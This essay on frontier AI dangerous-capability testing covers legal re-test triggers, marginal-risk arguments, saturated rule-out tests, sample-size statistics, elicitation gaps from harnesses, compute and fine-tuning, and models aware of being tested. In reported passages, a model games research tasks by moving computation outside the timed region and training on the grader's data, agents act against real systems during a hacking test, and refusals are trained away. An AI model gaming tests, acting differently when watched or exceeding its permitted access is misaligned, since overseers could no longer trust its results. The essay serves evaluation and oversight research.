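| EU Code | Good reason to think that the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools or a serious incident | Six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Updated report to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the developer's framework; summaries of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Developer | Published report; serious incidents reported to the state within 15 days |
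| RAISE Act | New or substantially modified frontier model | Yearly review of the developer's framework | Developer, with a new state office overseeing | Published report; serious incidents reported to the state within 72 hours |

The EU Code comes closest to a proper set of re-test triggers. It covers changes in the model or its use and evidence that the old tests were misleading, with a six-month interval as a backstop. Google DeepMind similarly looks for a material gain that could undermine an earlier finding.

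California's law leaves more to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified". But the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives a published promise to re-test some legal force, so a company's lawyers might advise it to promise less.

Legal requirements can also lead a company to return to a subject it had dropped. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for its regulatory duties, includes the closely related risk of harmful manipulation.

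All these rules use training compute to decide which models they cover. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the EU threshold. Both states apply their strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

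A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A new model with that ability would then be far below the American threshold and just above the European one. A model trained a few months later with the same ability would be below both.

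The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold fairly quickly, through a delegated act rather than a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions, including the compute threshold, every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. Compute thresholds thus need expiry dates or triggers of their own, which California's yearly review partly provides.

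### When other companies' models change the answer

When a developer's tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, safeguards on that model may do little good if anyone can already download an equally capable model without them. All three companies allow some version of this argument, which is based on marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what is already there.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It may also accept weaker protection against model theft if a thief could get the same capabilities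 elsewhere. At Anthropic, the board and the oversight trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if marginal risk plays a major role in it.

Developers mostly keep their definitions of dangerous capabilities fixed. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. This is sensible, because if the baseline were updated as new models came out, a very dangerous model would pass as harmless once a few others like it existed. With a fixed baseline, the developer still has to admit that its model has reached the threshold, even if it then argues for weaker safeguards.

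An invented example shows why the argument is tempting. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and a second one like it raises the chance to 1.1%, since most attackers need only one model. Safeguards on the second model would prevent 1 percentage point of risk if the first didn't exist, but only 0.1 points if the first has already been released.

Those safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems, and it estimates that monitoring its own research adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admits that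 this situation hasn't arisen yet.

The same numbers also show a flaw in the argument. Once both models are out, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, so neither has a reason to act, even though together they are responsible for 1.1 points. OpenAI's rule against going below a rival's level doesn't fully solve this. If OpenAI moves to just above the weakest developer, a third company with the same rule can do the same, and most of the industry could end up close to the weakest developer's level without anyone breaking a promise.

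The comparison is also hard to get right, because a developer can usually judge a rival's model only from outside and has an interest in finding it just as dangerous as its own. If the rival's model is slightly worse at the hardest step of making a weapon, the developer's release may add most of the risk.

Finally, a marginal-risk judgment can go out of date because the world gets safer. If the rival in the example adds good safeguards or withdraws its model, the second developer's safeguards are worth a full point again. A developer that has relied on this argument should reconsider it whenever the rival's model or safeguards change. The argument lasts longer when the rival has released the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. But the released model will become less dangerous relative to newer ones, so a comparison with a two-year-old open model does little to justify weak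 safeguards on a much stronger one.

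## When a test can no longer show that a capability is absent

Nobody can directly test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the amateur would have to make one. Developers test something easier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can help someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. If the model can't do that, it presumably can't help someone make the weapon either.

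Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls a test meant to show that a model lacks an ability a rule-out evaluation. If the model scores above a set level, Anthropic concludes only that this test can't rule the ability out. To show that a model has the ability, the company uses separate rule-in evaluations with a higher bar.

The reasoning assumes that any model capable of the dangerous act could also pass the easier test. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel either.

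How much a pass tells the developer depends on how many harmless models would pass too. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass. If a share q of harmless models would also pass, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

When q is 20%, a pass raises the chance from 10% to 36%, which is worrying but far from proof. When q is 95%, a pass raises it only to 10.5%. The test is then saturated, and the developer knows little more than it did before testing.

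A model that fails an easier test may still pass a harder one. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, just short of the 22.5 that Anthropic expects from a model that can reliably do a few hours of engineering work. Yet in a test meant for a higher threshold, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that even a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI models, so failing an "easy" test is weaker evidence of a model's limits than of a person's.

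*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, calls for a large margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. It also predicts that developers will eventually lose the ability to justify safety by showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of those abilities, and an accurate test could not then rule them out.

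### How many failures are enough

Even when a model fails every attempt, the developer has to decide how many attempts are enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper, treat this as a standard statistical test. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt. If it makes n independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

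(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and 100 in a row with a rate as high as 3%. To bound the rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 failures in a row.

Many real trials are much smaller. Anthropic gave 12 biologists access to Claude Mythos Preview and asked them to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. None produced a complete one. By the formula, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as 22%. Anthropic also counted the errors in each protocol, which gives more information than pass or fail, but 12 people are still too few to rule out occasional success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims based on them.

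A plan for exactly 299 attempts would also fail many acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, which is under the 1% limit, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. After one success, the developer needs 473 attempts in total to show that the rate is below 1%, and after two successes, the developer needs 628.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest saving effort with a sequential test, in which the developer reassesses the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a dangerous success rate of 1% from a harmless rate of 0.1%, with a 5% chance of error either way. Each failure is slightly more likely under the harmless rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "harmless" by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success divides those odds by ten. The developer can stop after 326 straight failures,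 while a test with a fixed number of attempts and the same error rates would need 628 attempts. One success along the way requires about 254 extra failures to offset it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Testing for several dangerous abilities takes more attempts per ability. If a model had ten such abilities, each right at the limit, ten independent tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one about 40% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by ten, which raises the requirement for each ability from 299 attempts without a success to 528.

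These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble real misuse. Running ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 attempts, but if the model fails each task for the same reason every time, the developer has learned about only ten tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model that scores 60% on a test set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that real tasks don't come from a test set. An attacker can choose the tasks the model is best at, do the hardest steps without it and try again after a failure.

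Retries matter most when the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked. A hacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and will know when one works. Someone with 100 virus protocols, of which one is correct, would still have to find the right one in a laboratory. A 1% limit on the success rate per attempt is therefore much too high for hacking, but perhaps reasonable for some biological tasks.

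More trials can't make up for weak elicitation either. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first try and 100% with several tries. Ten thousand extra trials in the original set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Like OpenAI, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test gives only a lower bound on capability. For misuse, they accept a weaker standard, under which testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Testers may have an advantage because they can use versions without safeguards.

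### Tests that newer models have outgrown

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, give an idea of how fast a difficult test can become easy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% with tools in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Tools such as web search raise scores, so the two 2026 results are the fairer comparison. In the nine months between them, the share of questions that Anthropic's newest model missed fell from 47% to 26%. Although the exam isn't a safety test, a test of similar difficulty written in early 2025 to rule out a capability would have been close to useless by the end of 2026.

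Something similar happened to Anthropic's own safety tests:

| Model and danger | Test result | Level for ruling the danger out | Evidence used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, automating AI research | 0.612 on a suite of research tasks | Below 0.6 | Survey of 16 staff |
| Opus 4.6, helping a state weapons programme | Above the lower limit on all six computational biology tasks | Below the lower limit | Trials with biologists and expert testers |
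| Opus 4.6, cyberattacks | About 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | None set | New safeguards and closer monitoring |
| Mythos Preview, automating AI research | 0.65 on the same research suite | Below 0.6 | Staff experience, survey of 18 and benchmark trends |
| Mythos Preview, known biological weapons | 0.81 and 0.94 on two virology tasks | Below 0.5 | Safeguards for a model that may have the ability |

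A few tests could still show that Mythos Preview lacked a capability. It could design DNA fragments that assembled correctly or that evaded DNA suppliers' screening, but it couldn't reliably design fragments that did both. It also didn't reach the 40-hour level on a task to write a compiler.

Anthropic admitted that after Opus 4.6 it could no longer use its existing hacking benchmarks to track progress. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview also got 100% on Cybench, so the two models looked the same on this test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because scores on many benchmarks were close to the maximum, which hid a large gap in the ability to write exploits.

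High scores can also be false. In one research task, Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the part of the program that the test was timing. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic caught both tricks and excluded the results.

Other companies have reached the limits of their tests too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety work, noted in 2025 that OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though the company judged that it hadn't reached the dangerous level. More recently, OpenAI had to replace its exploit test for Astra, and Google considered more than test scores when judging Gemini 4 Argon's effect on AI research.

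### Surveys, trials and trends

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher if the company spent three months improving its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. They either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 out of 16.

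The clarification was sensible, but Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who had said no, so the clarification could only lower the number of yes answers. The company also hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling out the ability.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't follow up with respondents, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. The raw answers are almost the same as for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable. Either the new abilities don't matter for this job or the survey isn't sensitive enough to detect them.

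Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's daily experience with Mythos Preview. In one case, the model wrote a tutorial with repeated factual errors, including an invented function. In another, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question it could have settled with a quick test. These are good reasons to doubt it could replace a researcher, but Anthropic concedes it is hard to show outsiders the basis for a judgment like this.

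Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and compared its recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. Progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period began. The threshold is roughly a doubling of progress caused by AI, so whether it had been crossed depended on what caused the speed-up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the main advances without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Saturation also weakens the trend measure, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview to give a precise measurement of its capabilities.

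Trials with people are closer to real misuse. In the virus trial, graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail:

| Model that participants used | Average critical errors out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Anthropic once planned to treat an average below 4.5 fatal errors as an important sign of danger. In the Opus 4.6 report it lowered this threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, so Mythos Preview would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The company made the change before it had the Mythos result, and a protocol with four fatal errors is useless as it stands. But the trial groups had only 10 or 12 people each, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over an extra day, so a difference of one or two errors may not mean much.

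Developers can also assume that the ability is present instead of trying to prove it absent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and relies on safeguards. This is the safer choice when the evidence is unclear, provided the safeguards work. But Anthropic still has to rule out the more serious ability to help with new kinds of weapon. It did this partly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was only modestly different and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below the threshold.

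Uncertainty about a threshold's wording can make it harder to show that a model falls below it. Anthropic noticed that its threshold for new weapons, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since they give experts "significant help" just by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the policy, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold. The old wording was clearly too broad, but when a threshold changes after a model has arguably crossed it, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was clarified or loosened.

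Outside evaluators are also short of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For its September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. In its November 2026 summary, METR judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

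Tests in areas other than weapons and research can also saturate. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, a version without the usual safety training scored in the range linked to the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic warned that the test appeared saturated and that it measured performance in a simulation.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

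Stein-Perlman (2025) made the best-known criticism before most of these cases, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, which looked at reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth, but OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model was still below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests without saying how people would score. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't say what those thresholds meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

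Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first gave the model one attempt per task on its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A user who can pick the best of several answers gets results closer to the second score.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly objected that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out automated research and released Opus 4.6 on the basis of a staff survey. He still thought the company was right to release the model, but warned that its process might not get the right answer for the next one. He was harsher about the latest Claude models in November, titling the section on automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

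A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post replied that the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as remembering a long project and learning from experience. A model can therefore beat experts on a test and still be little use to a terrorist, which makes high thresholds reasonable. This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof of danger. But it also means that the score no longer supports the claim of safety, so the company needs other evidence and should explain it. Stein-Perlman was asking for this, and most of his request would take little effort, because companies would only need to say how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

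Another commenter asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Nobody has settled this, but a company can at least meet standards it sets in advance. Anthropic's 2026 reports are better in this respect than the ones Stein-Perlman criticised. Anthropic now gives the rule-out levels, admits when a test is saturated and includes the awkward raw survey answers. Readers can see that the evidence is weak, which was often impossible before. Mowshowitz also thinks every other company's system is worse than Anthropic's, so companies that publish less shouldn't get credit for attracting fewer specific complaints.

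### Retiring a test at a set score

A simple remedy would be for a test to stop counting as evidence that a capability is absent once scores pass a level the developer published in advance. Stein-Perlman gives an example of what this could prevent. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier statement. Under this rule, anyone could have pointed out that the test had expired.

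The rule also needs an earlier warning level, because writing a replacement test takes time. Between February and November 2026, Claude's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 2.4 points a month. If a new test takes six months to build and scores rise at that rate, work should start when scores are at least 14 points below the level at which the old test lapses. Anthropic's research suite had no such margin. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just over the limit of 0.6, and Anthropic was still reporting results from the same suite two model releases later.

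A warning level can fail to give advance notice when scores jump. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%. If a safety judgment had a warning set at 50% and lapsed at 65%, the same release would have triggered both. Developers should have some much harder tests ready before they need them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study, similarly recommends dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

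A hard test also stays informative for longer than a quiz that experts find easy, because it leaves more room for scores to rise. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a task in which models design genetic sequences that nobody has published, and compared the results with those of 57 skilled people. The model beat three-quarters of them on average but not the best one.

A lapse rule would give developers a reason to keep scores low, because poor elicitation would make a test last longer. The rule should therefore use the best score anyone has achieved with the model, including outside researchers. Anthropic already does part of this for its automated biology tests by reporting the highest score from several versions of a model.

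The consequences of a lapse should also be limited. The developer could no longer cite the test as evidence that the ability is absent, and would have to offer another argument or add the safeguards for a model that has it. It shouldn't have to declare the model dangerous, because many harmless models will pass an easy test. It should keep publishing the scores, marked as expired, so that readers can compare models over time.

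With those limits, the rule seems worth adopting. It takes little effort, outsiders can check it, and it stops a company from relying on a test it has already discredited. It doesn't improve the evidence that replaces the test, but developers could apply a similar rule to that evidence. For instance, before its next staff survey, Anthropic could publish the number of yes answers at which it would no longer rule the ability out.

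## How a model can become more capable after it was tested

Even a hard test measures a model only as the testers used it, and users may later get much better results from the same model. The model's weights determine how it responds to a given input, but users choose the input, how long the model works and what software runs around it. Engineers call this software a harness or scaffold. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a scaffold calls the model repeatedly without changing it and uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

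*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the basic methods to 2022 and 2023, when researchers got better results by having models write out their reasoning, taking the most common of several answers, or letting models call other programs. The gains below are from 2025 and 2026.

### Better prompts and more computation

Sometimes changing the wording of a prompt is enough to make a model more capable. *Augur* (2026), which describes a decision-making tool, tested a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 11 cases in which it had to choose one of five actions. With a generic prompt, the model scored 0% because it kept naming actions that weren't on the list. With the prompt from the finished product, it scored 73%. Eleven cases are too few to show how big such effects usually are, and the better prompt mainly fixed the format of the answers. But a tester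 who had only the generic prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

Users can also let a model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) than testers usually allow:

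| Test | Usual limit in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

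The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are weak evidence because the extended limit was less than double the usual one. HealthBench is a better counterexample because using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two large averages have a spread of more than ten points, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems.

The most worrying result for safety is on hacking puzzles, where the scores of all ten models AISI tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so nobody knows how high they would go. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. A developer that keeps the same token limit from one generation to the next may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

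Feedback also improves performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the model's score by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. Hackers often get this feedback automatically.

More computation doesn't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. A much higher limit brought almost no improvement, apparently because the model had been using its tokens unproductively.

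### New tools and teams of agents

Qian and colleagues had stronger AI models build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The builders saw 195 sample questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builders could write any prompts or programs, but they couldn't train the weaker model. On the full set of 3,900 questions, the best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

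Most of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, which sorted questions by type and enforced the answer format. In one of the four question sets, the builders found rules that could answer every question, so the gain partly reflects the code rather than how well GPT-5.4-mini reasons. But an attacker cares only whether the whole system works, and doesn't need to be good at building harnesses, since another AI model can build one.

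Dangerous tasks may be less regular than these puzzles. Stronger models also seem to benefit less from a harness. On a software test in *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full-featured harness beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by only 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which five harnesses on the same model differed by 27.4 points and another in which the differences were 0 to 8 points. Many such comparisons rely on a single run, so some of the reported gains may be noise.

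The evidence for teams of agents is weaker still. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team's success rate on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, was 11.2 points higher than the standard single agent's. But one agent with improved instructions and the same number of model calls as the team gained 9.7 points, and the difference between the two was within the noise. *PACE* (2026) collected 358 comparisons between a team and a single pass by one agent, and the team did better in only 37% of them. In a customer-service test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), teams ranged from 2.7 points better than a single agent to 80.7 points worse.

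Teams of agents do best when they can split a task into independent parts. *PACE* cites gains in looking up financial information and losses in software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. Agents can easily divide up a search for security flaws in thousands of programs. They can also divide up the work of trying many ideas for breaking a cryptographic scheme, as in the attack on HAWK. A developer that tests only a single agent could therefore underestimate what a team can do on these tasks by more than the averages suggest.

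### Further training and learning on the job

Users can train a model further if they have its weights or the developer offers training as a service. Simple cases no longer require much expertise, because an AI agent can run the training. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent raised a model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 51.8 points with the first half of its token budget and by another 9.8 with the rest. On harder tasks, the agent's gains soon levelled off because it kept refining its original strategy when it needed a different one.

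A model can also improve during use without any change to its weights, if it keeps notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Over four rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 39.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% without the notes. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, reached 2.6 times its baseline with corrections and 1.6 times when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

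The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agents also faced the same tasks in every round, so much of the gain may come from remembering answers. Even so, the notes helped other models. Mistral Large scored 22.4 points above its baseline when it read the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. If this also works for harmful tasks, one group's experience could improve many people's agents at once.

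If the weights changed during use, the model could lose its safeguards as well as gain skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical model that learns from satisfied users. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the model gradually learns to give in when someone objects, even though no one has attacked it.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got out of a model and what the best-equipped user could get out of it. Suppose a developer rules out a danger if the model scores below L on a test. If testers reach a score of T and the best-equipped user could reach U, the gap is U − T and the margin is L − T. The developer's judgment holds only if the margin is larger than the gap. The developer knows T but can only estimate U.

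In a 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI reported letting models use tools or make parallel attempts in tests for dangerous capabilities. Both also tested versions of their models without the usual safeguards. None of the seven reported training a model specifically for the dangerous task, as a determined user might.

Testers also face limits that attackers can ignore. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers would have it, and some of the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI then paused its riskiest tests and tightened access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This was responsible, but it could widen the elicitation gap because criminals won't restrict their agents in the same way.

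*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to extrapolate from its own elicitation resources to those of the likely attackers. The assessment gives the company credit for this but asks what resources it assumes attackers have. For computation, at least, a developer can put a number on the allowance. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the token limit b:

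g = (score at b − score at b/2) / log₁₀(2).

The score rises by g points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the test used b tokens and an attacker could use B, a developer could add g × log₁₀(B/b) to the measured score.

Suppose a model scores 37% on a hacking test with 5 million tokens per task and 40% with 10 million, and the developer's limit is 50%. Then g, the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens, is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. An attacker who can use 300 million tokens per task has 30 times as many as the testers used, which adds about 15 points. The adjusted score is 55%, which is above the limit, so the developer can't rule the danger out.

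This extrapolation is rough. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens but the gains eventually diminished, so a straight line may exaggerate the effect of a very large budget. But the allowance covers only computation. Better tools and further training would need their own allowances, and adding these together could count some gains twice, because a good harness often works partly by using more tokens. It is safer to measure the combined effect of the strongest known methods.

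### Training a model for the worst case

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff tested how capable they could make the larger one in biology and hacking by training it further (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

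The staff first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities about the same. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to make better use of a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have shown what the model could do after retraining. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

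The model's hacking ability hardly changed. Staff trained it on 264 puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing rarely helped. Wallace and colleagues think general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, held it back. They estimate it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set, which might be practical for someone searching public code in private but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

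OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, which it had rated below the High level. The retrained model scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest, and it did no better than o3 on hacking. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version, but it is only a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list simple harnesses and small training sets among the study's limitations, and they didn't try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. The study also couldn't test later tools, and anyone who kept the 2025 weights can now combine them with harnesses that an AI model designed in 2026. Wallace and colleagues add that several open releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

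Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so their developer needs a larger safety margin beforehand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends more cautious triggers for testing such models. It notes that the largest models take a lot of computation and skill to run and retrain, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But ordinary users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, even by training it on harmless data.

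### Models that suspect a test

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so a low score is weaker evidence that it can't or won't do something dangerous.

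The 43% figure comes from an audit of behaviour and doesn't mean that the model hid its abilities in those transcripts, since a model can notice a test and still do its best. Anthropic reports how often its models show this awareness but, as cheema complains, says little about how it changes what they do. Until developers can measure that effect, they have no good way to calculate how much to allow for it. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

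### What should reopen a judgment

Company rules and the EU Code already treat some new tools and further training as reasons to test again. A developer controls when it launches a tool, so it can repeat the relevant tests with the tool connected before customers get access. Developers should also treat a memory shared by several agents as a new tool, and repeat the tests as the memory fills up.

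Before a developer lets customers fine-tune a model, it should review any safety judgment that depends on the model refusing harmful requests, because fine-tuning can remove those refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, while its published tests for dangerous capabilities covered only the version with safeguards. The paper also cites research showing that attackers can get around the moderation on fine-tuning services. The review should therefore include testing what the model can do after its refusals have been trained away.

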